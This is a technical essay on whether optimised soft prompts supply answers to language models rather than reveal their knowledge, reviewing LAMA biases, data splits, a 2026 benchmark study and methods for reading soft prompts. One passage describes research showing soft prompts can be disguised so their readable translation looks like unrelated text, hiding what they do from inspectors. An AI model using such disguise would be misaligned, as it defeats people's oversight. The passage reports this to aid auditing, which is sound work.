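In LAMA, the five most common objects of a relation cover 48.0 per cent of its facts on average. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a test called WIKI-UNI with the same 41 relations, but made every object of a relation occur equally often. In WIKI-UNI, the five most common objects cover only 7.8 per cent. With LAMA's hand-written templates, the larger BERT got 30.4 per cent right on LAMA and 16.5 per cent on WIKI-UNI.

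BERT's answers changed little on the new test. Its five most frequent answers per relation made up 57.9 per cent of its predictions on LAMA and still 52.2 per cent on WIKI-UNI. To see how much the template alone determined these answers, the team hid the subject, leaving inputs like "___ was born in ___". In more than half the relations, the distribution of answers correlated above 0.6 with BERT's predictions for the full sentences.

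The evidence doesn't fully support Cao and colleagues' conclusion that earlier scores measured how well the prompts fitted the dataset's answers, not how well BERT retrieves facts. Always giving the most common answer would score 1.7 per cent on WIKI-UNI, and BERT scored almost ten times as much. Balancing the answers also brings in more facts with rare answers, which may have appeared less often in BERT's training data. Some of the drop may therefore come from facts that BERT doesn't know, and the rest from guesses that no longer work.

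Their results for prompt search are more worrying. The hand-written template for workplaces, "___ used to work in ___", scored 11.0 per cent. A mined prompt, "___ was born in ___", scored 40.3 per cent, although it asks about birthplace. With the subject hidden, BERT's answers to the mined prompt were much closer to LAMA's distribution of workplaces, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions) of 2.21, compared with 19.07 for the template. The mined prompt may also have scored higher because people often work where they were born. A correct answer given for either reason would not show that BERT had learned where the person worked.

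One remedy is to balance the answers in the test set. Youssef and colleagues describe another, from 2023, which corrects the optimised prompt. It makes all candidate answers equally probable when the prompt contains no subject, and raises the probability of the correct answer when the subject is present.

### Names and linked facts

BERT often assigns people a native language that fits their name, whether or not it has any information about them. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, therefore created LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names") by removing questions with overly helpful names from LAMA. One filter deletes questions whose answer appears in the subject's name. Another queries BERT about each part of a person's name. If BERT classes "Jean" or "Marais" as a common French name, the filter deletes the question about the native language of the actor Jean Marais. If it classes neither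 as French, the researchers accept a correct answer as sufficient evidence that BERT knows the fact.

*A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compares scores on the two versions for six models given extra factual training. On the largest part of LAMA, the models scored between 24.4 and 32.0 per cent. On the filtered version, their scores were 6.1 to 9.1 points lower. A model may know some of the deleted facts, so the difference doesn't measure only lucky guesses.

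A rule that links names to answers can be in the prompt or in the weights. A soft prompt might learn from its training facts that people called Jean speak French. A network trained on ordinary text may have learned the same rule before the search, and will then answer "French" with almost any prompt. In the second case, the weights supplied information about the name "Jean", not about Jean Marais. A matched control network would make the same guess. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) mentions a related hypothesis, that a network chooses, among words of the right type, the one most similar to the subject, much like a nearest-neighbour search.

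Even when a dataset is split at random, the test items can repeat facts that the search has already used. In Li and colleagues' experiment with arbitrary word labels, a new sentence could contain words whose labels the search had already used. To keep the test labels unseen, the experimenter would have to put all occurrences of a word on the same side of the split.

A text can still give away an answer after the answer has been deleted. Cao and colleagues put a paragraph of retrieved text in front of LAMA's questions, which raised BERT's accuracy from 30.4 to 41.4 per cent. When they masked the right answer wherever it appeared in the paragraph, accuracy was still 35.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by 21.2 points where BERT could reconstruct the masked word from the rest of the paragraph, and by 7.0 points where it couldn't. An experimenter could similarly look for links between training and test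 facts by giving a matched control network the training facts as ordinary text and checking whether it can predict the test facts.

### Splitting by answer

A stricter split puts all facts that share an answer on the same side. If Florence is the birthplace of anyone in the test set, nobody in the training set was born there. The search then can't learn that Florence is a common answer or that certain names go with it.

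Qin and Eisner tried this with their mixtures of soft prompts, which they started from mined prompts. The table compares the results, in per cent correct, with those from the ordinary split.

| Model and split | Mined prompts | After optimisation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, ordinary split | 34.1 | 50.7 | 16.6 |
| Smaller BERT, no shared answers | 18.9 | 23.0 | 4.1 |
| Larger BERT, ordinary split | 39.4 | 51.6 | 12.2 |
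| Larger BERT, no shared answers | 23.8 | 27.0 | 3.2 |

For both models, only about a quarter of the gain remained. Qin and Eisner emphasise that the prompts still helped with answers they had not been optimised for. But their main claim, that earlier work had underestimated the knowledge in language models, rests mostly on the larger gains, which shrink when the search can't learn which answers are common.

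The smaller gains may be underestimates. The search raises the probability of the training answers. Because of how the facts were split, all of those answers are wrong in the test, so a prompt has to overcome this bias. The two test sets also contain different facts, as the lower scores of the mined prompts show.

Splitting the facts by answer does not remove other regularities. A soft prompt can still learn that the answer should be a city, or learn to copy a word from the subject, and the network can still use what it has already learned about Italian names.

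### Overlap with the network's own training text

Test facts can also overlap with the network's training text. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained BERT and GPT-2 further on sets of 99,000 sentences, each with a different mix of general web text and Wikipedia passages linked to LAMA's facts. The table gives the percentage of LAMA's facts, over 32 relations, that three versions of each model got right.

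| Further training | Smaller BERT | Smallest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 16.9 |
| Web text only | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| LAMA passages only | 40.2 | 26.8 |

Cao and colleagues treat the overlap as a bias, and it does bias comparisons between models. BERT's original training text included Wikipedia and GPT-2's didn't, so BERT's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it is better at learning facts. After both models had trained on the LAMA passages, BERT's lead shrank from 20.3 to 13.3 points.

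This overlap is what we want to detect when deciding whether a network knows a fact, because the knowledge comes from training text. The last two rows resemble a test with a matched control network. Both versions of BERT had the same amount of extra training, but only one trained on the LAMA passages, and it scored 9.6 points higher. Part of that difference must have another cause, because training on web text lowered the other version's score below BERT's starting point. Wikipedia passages about other facts would have made a better control.

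The experiment used ordinary prompts. Cao and colleagues left optimised prompts out of their causal analysis because tuning adds parameters and further unknown correlations.

### Targets that contain no fact

An experimenter can also leave facts out of the target. The program might optimise a prompt to make the network begin its reply with "The answer is", and the experimenter would then check what follows. If the next word is "Florence", the search can't have put it there, because no birthplace was a target. This holds only if the experimenter doesn't run many such searches and keep the one that leads to "Florence".

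A very broad target serves the same purpose. *Soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance*, an earlier post on Nordby's method, describes a soft prompt optimised only to predict ordinary text from a large, general collection, with no particular answer chosen in advance. The prompt reversed the fine-tuning of TinyLlama, a small chat model.

These prompts are useful because a network can fail a test even when it has the knowledge. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a model that scored no better than chance because it didn't follow the task's output format, but could do well with another. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test, requires models to put the letter of their answer inside a tag, and acknowledges that scores may therefore reflect the ability to follow instructions as well as regional knowledge.

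A prompt can raise accuracy without containing the answer. Cao and colleagues put ten solved examples before each question, none with the same answer as the question, and the larger BERT's accuracy rose from 30.4 to 36.2 per cent. On questions about country of citizenship, accuracy rose by 43.4 points and the share of answers that were countries rose by 84.2 points. Among candidates of the right type, however, the correct answer rose in rank in 33.1 per cent of cases and fell in 31.5 per cent, so the examples hardly helped BERT choose between one country and another.

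Cao and colleagues present this as a limitation because the examples improved the type of answer and not the prediction of facts, but it is an advantage for our purposes. If the prompt indicates only that the answer is a country and the network then picks Norway, the information that singled out Norway came from the weights or the question. The network may still have been guessing from a Norwegian name in the question.

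### The 2026 evaluation with ten soft tokens

*Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, June 2026) proposed soft prompts as a standard way to separate knowledge from format. Some of the team work for Aleph Alpha, a German company that builds language models. Such a company has a direct use for the method, which is meant to show early and cheaply which way of training a model works best.

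The team tested seven models on seven datasets. In each test, they put ten soft tokens in front of the input and optimised them for 80 steps on about 640 examples from the dataset's training questions, keeping the model frozen. For a model with 7 billion weights, the ten tokens contain about 0.0006 per cent as many numbers as the model has weights, and the search takes about a minute and a half. The model then answered separate test questions with the same ten tokens.

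One of the datasets, GSM8K, contains maths word problems and requires the final answer in a form such as "#### 16". In a blog post about the paper, Erkan gives an example in which a base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions, correctly calculates that a girl has 16 seashells, but then repeats the question and answers 8. With the soft prompt, the model does the calculation, writes "#### 16" and stops.

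The team uses two measures. Format-following accuracy is the share of replies in the required form, whether right or wrong. Knowledge accuracy is the share of correct answers, regardless of form. A multiple-choice answer counts as correct if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. For open questions, the team uses another language model, Qwen3-32B, to check whether the right answer appears anywhere in the reply.

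According to Erkan, format-following rose to between 90 and 100 per cent during the search, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Multiple-choice tasks needed about 40 search steps, and open questions needed about 80. Without a soft prompt, base models scored close to zero on many of the tests, even with three solved examples in the input. With a soft prompt, their scores came close to those of models that had been through the later training. Soft prompts also made the ranking of the base models a more reliable predictor of their ranking after that training.

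The flat knowledge accuracy is the best evidence that the search did not supply the answers. If the soft tokens had taught the model new facts or better arithmetic, this measure should have risen. But the check on open questions could miss some learning, because a model that rambles has more chances to mention the right answer than one that stops after a single answer. In the seashell example, the untuned reply contains both 16 and 8. An improvement in arithmetic could therefore have offset the loss of those extra chances and kept the measure flat.

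Ten vectors may have enough capacity to learn the task as well as the format, although Erkan argues that they have just enough for the format. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common size for such models, hold about 655,000 bits, or roughly 1,000 bits for each of the 640 training examples. A short answer needs far fewer. The separate test questions and the short search are better safeguards than the number of vectors. The team chose 80 steps because the format was nearly perfect by then and knowledge accuracy had not risen, so the finding may not hold for longer searches.

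The targets also contained the right answers to the training questions, not just the format. An experimenter could test whether this matters by shuffling those answers among the questions, so that "#### 16" follows a different problem. If a soft prompt trained on the shuffled answers improved test scores just as much, the correct answers would have contributed nothing. Neither the paper's abstract nor Erkan's account of the experiments mentions a random network or a network that lacked the relevant knowledge.

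Related methods handle format differently. *ListQA* (2026) gives 34 models an ordinary instruction, without a search that could add information, and scores factual accuracy separately from format. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend training every model on a test's training data before comparing them. They describe the result as the performance a model can achieve after adaptation, which differs from what it knew beforehand.

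### Facts and abilities

GSM8K tests an ability. Held-out testing is weaker evidence for abilities than for facts, because a search can teach a network a rule from some examples, and the rule will then work on new ones. For example, the soft prompt trained on an untrained transformer made it predict new sequences of coin flips. Developers also use soft prompts to transfer rules on purpose. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses them to make a model's ratings match those of human annotators more closely.

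An arbitrary fact is one that can't be derived from other facts. Dante's birthplace, for example, can't be worked out from other people's birthplaces, whereas someone who can multiply can work out 17 × 24 without having seen the answer. A prompt might teach a network to look up birthplaces, but the lookup only works for people whose birthplaces are in the weights. So if the network gets many arbitrary held-out facts right, a skill taught by the prompt doesn't explain where the answers came from.

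Most real facts are partly predictable. A person's name and nationality give clues to their birthplace, and the capital of Sarajevo Canton can be guessed from the canton's name. The objection is strongest for facts like these, where a guessing rule may do as well as knowledge.

An experimenter testing for an ability has to ask how much of it the network learned during the search. Comparison with a random network can't settle this, because the trained network may just have learned faster. In the seashell example, the untuned model's calculation is better evidence. It reached 16 before the search, so the soft prompt wasn't needed to teach the arithmetic, at least for that problem.

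### One held-out fact or the whole set

If a network gets far more held-out facts right than any guesser could, we can conclude that it knows some of them. But any single correct answer, such as one about Donne, could still be a guess.

Zhong and colleagues' scores on birthplaces give an idea of the difference: 20.6 per cent for pretrained BERT with soft prompts, and 6.4 per cent for the random network retrained on the training facts. If BERT knows a share k of the facts and guesses the others with 6.4 per cent accuracy, then

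k + (1 − k) × 0.064 = 0.206

so k is about 15 per cent. On these assumptions, BERT knows roughly 143 of the 944 birthplaces and guessed another 51 correctly. A correct answer picked at random has about a 74 per cent chance of being one that BERT knows. If BERT guesses better than the baseline, perhaps because it has read more about names, the chance is lower.

The chance of a correct guess also depends on the answer. Suppose a network outputs "London" for 30 of every 100 English writers whose birthplace it doesn't know, and a certain small town for only 1 in 100. If it always answers correctly when it does know, it is 3.3 times as likely to answer "London" correctly with knowledge as without it, and 100 times as likely to name the small town correctly. Success on an unseen fact is therefore much stronger evidence of knowledge when the answer is one the network rarely guesses.

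To test one fact, the experimenter can optimise the prompt on other facts of the same relation and then ask about the one left out. Using the same prompt with invented people with similar names shows how much of the result comes from guessing. If the network answers "London" for Donne and for most of the invented English poets, that answer is no evidence that it knows about Donne. If it gives that answer only for Donne, it is probably not relying on a general rule about English names.

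Changing the form of the subject's name is a less reliable test, because a network may know a fact under one name but not another. In 2022, Cao and colleagues found that BERT gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". When they varied the subjects' names, each of their four models kept the same answer for fewer than 40 per cent of the facts on average.

Conclusions about the set apply only to facts chosen in a similar way. LAMA's facts come from Wikidata and have single-token answers, so a score on them can't be extended to everything the network might know. *Beyond Questions* (2026) has models generate facts about randomly selected entities, which gives a broader sample than a fixed list of questions.

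## Can reading the optimised prompt reveal where the answer came from?

If people could read an optimised prompt, they could check whether it contains the answer. The prompt "Dante was born in" requires the network to supply the answer, but adding "the great Florentine" after "Dante" reveals it. Gradient searches rarely produce prompts this clear, so someone has to translate them first.

### Why the nearest words mislead

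The simplest translation replaces each soft token with the word whose embedding scores highest against it, using the same scoring as a readout. With the earlier invented embeddings for "Florence" (0.9, 0.2), "Rome" (0.8, 0.3) and "banana" (−0.5, 0.7), the soft token (0.1, 2) gives scores of 0.49, 0.68 and 1.35, so it is translated as "banana". The soft token (−3, 0.5) is also translated as "banana", although it is a very different vector and may affect the network very differently.

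Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how much freedom this leaves. They optimised soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. At the same time, they pulled the soft tokens towards the embeddings of an unrelated text by minimising

task loss + γ × (squared distance from the text's embeddings) / L

where L is the number of soft tokens and γ, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the pull. The unrelated texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences.

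On four of the five tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94 per cent, and accuracy was at most 2 per cent lower than when the prompt was not pulled towards a text. With one prompt, the model sorted news articles by topic with 89.2 per cent accuracy, but the prompt's nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. With another, the model graded film reviews, but the nearest words read as a line of computer code. Pulling a prompt towards a correct description of its task lowered accuracy about as much as pulling it towards an irrelevant text.

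Prompts were easier to disguise in larger models. The loss of accuracy on film reviews fell from 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to disguise. With only four soft tokens, the overlap stayed below 60 per cent.

The nearest words can still hint at where the answer came from. In one prompt for grading film reviews, the only word that differed from the chosen sentence was "terrible", one of the five grades. If "Florence" is among the nearest words, the experimenter has reason to suspect that the prompt supplied the answer, but its absence doesn't rule this out. Khashabi and colleagues also warn that a company could show its customers an innocent reading of a prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly.

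The nearest words are unreliable even when the search isn't designed to disguise its prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (September 2026) optimises soft prompts that help a model find objects in images. When the researchers replaced each soft token with its nearest word, some of the improvement remained on six of eight datasets, and about a third of it remained overall. In the same paper's experiment on adding and multiplying numbers, which used four prompts of ten soft tokens each, all 40 soft tokens had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol.

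### Asking a model what the prompt means

Newer methods use a language model to interpret the whole prompt. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) have the model describe its own soft prompt. They run the model on the prompt, copy the vectors that one layer computes, and insert them into a second input after a few example descriptions, such as "Identify the political leaning of a text or author: left or right". The model then generates a description in the same style.

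One description of a prompt for sorting news articles was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which names all four categories. Descriptions were generally better for longer prompts and for prompts that performed better. The method also detected an unwanted reliance on certain words in some prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Predictions were more biased when those words appeared in the descriptions.

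A description can sound right and still miss much of what the prompt does. Four students rated 218 descriptions for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4. Of the 36 that shared the most words with a correct description, half received only a 2. Ramati and colleagues also used some accurate descriptions as prompts. On news articles, accuracy fell from 95 per cent with the soft prompt to 8.4 per cent with the description. They note that their method is meant to explain prompts rather than replace them, and that a description may not make the model answer with the category names.

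The results also depend on which layer the vectors come from and where they are inserted. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, report that most choices produce nonsense. The model they used has 1,024 possible combinations, and they picked the best one by comparing the output with known descriptions. An auditor who searched all 1,024 outputs for "Florence" might find it in one of them by chance.

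Their alternative is a translator, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they trained on pairs of soft prompts and texts. They trained one version on about 5,000 invented classification tasks with five categories each. On new tasks, it named 80 per cent of the categories. For a prompt that sorted sentences by musical instrument, it listed all five instruments but also the harp, cello and banjo, which were not among the categories. Soft prompts therefore contain recoverable information about specific output words, which suggests a translator could learn to find a hidden "Florence".

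A second version learned from written instructions for 539 varied tasks. When its translations were used as prompts on 96 other tasks, the outputs scored 0.22 on average for similarity to the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. That was about 32 per cent of what the soft prompts achieved. Even human-written instructions scored only 0.24 on the training tasks, so much of a soft prompt's effect may come from details that a short description leaves out, such as the answer format or patterns in the examples.

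This translator was trained only on descriptions of tasks, so it will probably describe a task even when the prompt mainly contains an answer. Its output can also be fluent but wrong. Given a prompt for grading film reviews, it produced instructions for sorting sentences into invitations, calls to retweet and other information. Kongsomjit and colleagues say that it learned to state what a task is, but not how the prompt solves it.

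### Did the description come from the prompt?

A translation may be useful even if little of it came from the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes a control for this. With the soft prompt in place, the model describes the objects in each training image, then condenses these descriptions into one written instruction, which the researchers test without any soft tokens. In the control, they repeat every step without the soft prompt.

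The written instructions scored 12.5 out of 100 for finding objects, compared with 10.8 when the model received only the names of the objects. The control scored 12.2, so describing the images and summarising the descriptions accounted for 1.4 of the 1.7 points gained. Without the control, the whole gain would have looked like the result of successfully translating the soft prompt. The soft prompt helped on ten datasets and hurt on the other ten, so the remaining 0.3 points could easily be chance.

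The researchers had more success in the arithmetic experiment. When they asked about the soft tokens alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When two numbers followed the soft tokens, as in training, it often named the right operation, but it frequently mistook one of the addition prompts for a request to continue a sequence. The model still gave the right sum 96 per cent of the time with that prompt, so a prompt can work well even when the model can't describe it.

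They also found that the soft tokens came to resemble the model's vectors for pictures of an object when the object's name was removed from the question, but not when the name was left in. A search can evidently put into the prompt what the question leaves out, which for "Dante was born in" is "Florence".

All three methods have been tried on prompts for whole tasks, but not on a prompt for a single fact. Even if a reading included "Florence", we couldn't tell whether the answer came from the prompt or from the network's weights. If the prompt only asks for Dante's birthplace, a network with the answer in its weights may mention Florence while describing the prompt. The copied vectors in Ramati and colleagues' method make this more likely, because the layers that computed them may already have added information from the weights.

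One could test such a method on prompts optimised for false answers. A prompt that makes the network output "Verona" as Dante's birthplace must contain most of that answer. If the method reports "Verona" for such prompts but only "place of birth" for prompts that elicit well-known facts, it can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

### The transplant test

Once a prompt is readable, an experimenter can test it without fully understanding it. One proposal is to give the prompt to a network that lacks the fact, such as a matched control network. If that network also answers "Florence", the prompt carried the answer. The experimenter should also ask that network the plain question, in case it can guess the answer.

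No team discussed here has run this test on a fact, but two have tried one model's prompts on another. Kongsomjit and colleagues gave their translated prompts to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and performance rose slightly. Fluent text can therefore work on a network that wasn't used to produce it, as the test requires.

Soft prompts transfer less well between models. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, soft prompts from one model scored 14.7 on that model but raised a newer model's score only from 9.9 to 10.7. (Another table in the paper gives 11.6 for the newer model.) The written versions scored 9.3 on the newer model, no better than using no prompt.

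The transplant test can therefore miss a forced answer in two ways. An odd string of tokens may force "Florence" only on the network it was optimised for. Translation may also remove the answer, turning a soft prompt that contains "Florence" into the harmless text "State the person's birthplace". To check for the first problem, the experimenter can transplant prompts optimised for false answers. If those also fail on the second network, a failure with "Florence" is only weak evidence that the prompt didn't force the answer.

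The second problem matters less if the translated text still works on the original network. Suppose "State the person's birthplace" makes that network answer "Florence" for Dante, and the control network can't answer. Then the text is good evidence that the original network knows the fact, whatever the soft prompt contained, because the text is an ordinary question that the experimenter happened to find with a search.

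### The rewording test

Another proposal is to change the prompt and see whether the answer changes as it should. If the prompt contains a question, the model should give the same answer when the prompt is paraphrased and a different answer for a different person, such as "London" for John Donne. If the prompt encodes a single answer, it should stop working when its wording changes, or the model should keep outputting "Florence" whoever the subject is.

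The table shows what one would expect from both tests, assuming that the original network knows where Dante and Donne were born.

| Prompt | Network without the fact | Original network, paraphrased | Original network, asked about Donne |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dante was born in" | Another city, or a guess | Florence | London |
| "Dante, the great Florentine, was born in" | Florence | Florence | Florence or London |
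| Odd tokens that force "Florence" | Unpredictable | No paraphrase possible | Florence |

The second row shows why paraphrasing the prompt is not enough to expose a hint. "Dante, a poet from Florence" is a faithful paraphrase of "Dante, the great Florentine", so it contains the same hint. Replacing Dante with another poet is a better test, particularly if the poet is invented, because the network then has no knowledge of the poet that could override the hint.

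Ordinary instructions do seem to still work when paraphrased. Kongsomjit and colleagues had a language model rephrase the instructions for their training tasks, and the paraphrases scored 0.27, while the originals scored 0.24. But recalling a fact can depend on exact wording, as with BERT's answers about DirectX, so a network may fail on a paraphrase even though it knows the fact.

The arithmetic prompts had a similar weakness. With one soft prompt in its usual position, the model multiplied two-digit numbers correctly 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt appeared inside differently worded questions, the model sometimes gave 53 × 93 as 4,949 or 4,989 instead of 4,929. Rewording disrupted the prompt even though it encoded a general task rather than a single answer.

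A prompt could also pass the test by forcing "Florence" only when the subject is Dante, and a soft prompt may well have the capacity to do this. The test also requires the subject's name to be outside the optimised part of the prompt, so that testers can replace it.

### Restricting the search to fluent text

Instead of translating a prompt afterwards, the experimenter can make the search look for readable text from the start. Khashabi and colleagues discuss a search that maximises

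P(desired output | prompt) × P(text of the prompt)

where the second factor is the probability that a language model gives to the text. They warn that if the network receives soft tokens and people see only the nearest words, this search can end in a readable text that has nothing to do with the prompt's effect. The network should therefore receive the text itself, as a hard prompt, so that the inspector reads exactly what the network processes.

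A fluent prompt can also encode less information about the answer. At about 5 bits per token, ten fluent tokens carry about 50 bits, compared with up to 170 for ten arbitrary tokens. But 50 bits is still more than enough to encode a one-word answer.

The formula can also be used to calculate when a search will add a hint. Maximising the product is the same as minimising the sum of the two surprisals. Suppose, with invented figures, that adding "the great Florentine" raises the prompt's surprisal by 9 bits. If the network doesn't know where Dante was born, the hint might lower the surprisal of "Florence" from 12 bits to 1. The sum then falls by 2 bits, so the search adds the hint. If the network knows the fact and the surprisal of "Florence" starts at 2 bits, the hint can lower it by at most 2. The sum then rises by at least 7 bits, so the search leaves the hint out.

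This only works if the model that scores fluency hasn't learned the fact either. A model trained on text about Dante will score "the great Florentine" as more fluent after his name than "the great Veronese". The fluency penalty is then smaller for a hint at the true answer than for a hint at a false one, so the search reaches "Florence" more easily than "Verona" even on a network that has learned nothing about Dante. It would be better to score fluency with a matched control network.

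Someone reading the prompt can catch an obvious hint like "Florentine" but may miss a subtler one. No reader would have seen a clue in the extra "a" that made BERT answer "bishop" more often. Banning the names of places and their inhabitants would therefore remove only some of the hints.

Khashabi and colleagues suggest narrower restrictions, such as allowing a search to replace a colour only with another colour. For birthplaces, an experimenter could write 64 questions without using the answer and let the search choose only among them. The choice can then carry at most 6 bits about the answer, and anyone can read all 64 questions. However, all 64 might fail, even on a network that knows the fact. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that several attempts to make soft prompts more readable also made them less effective.
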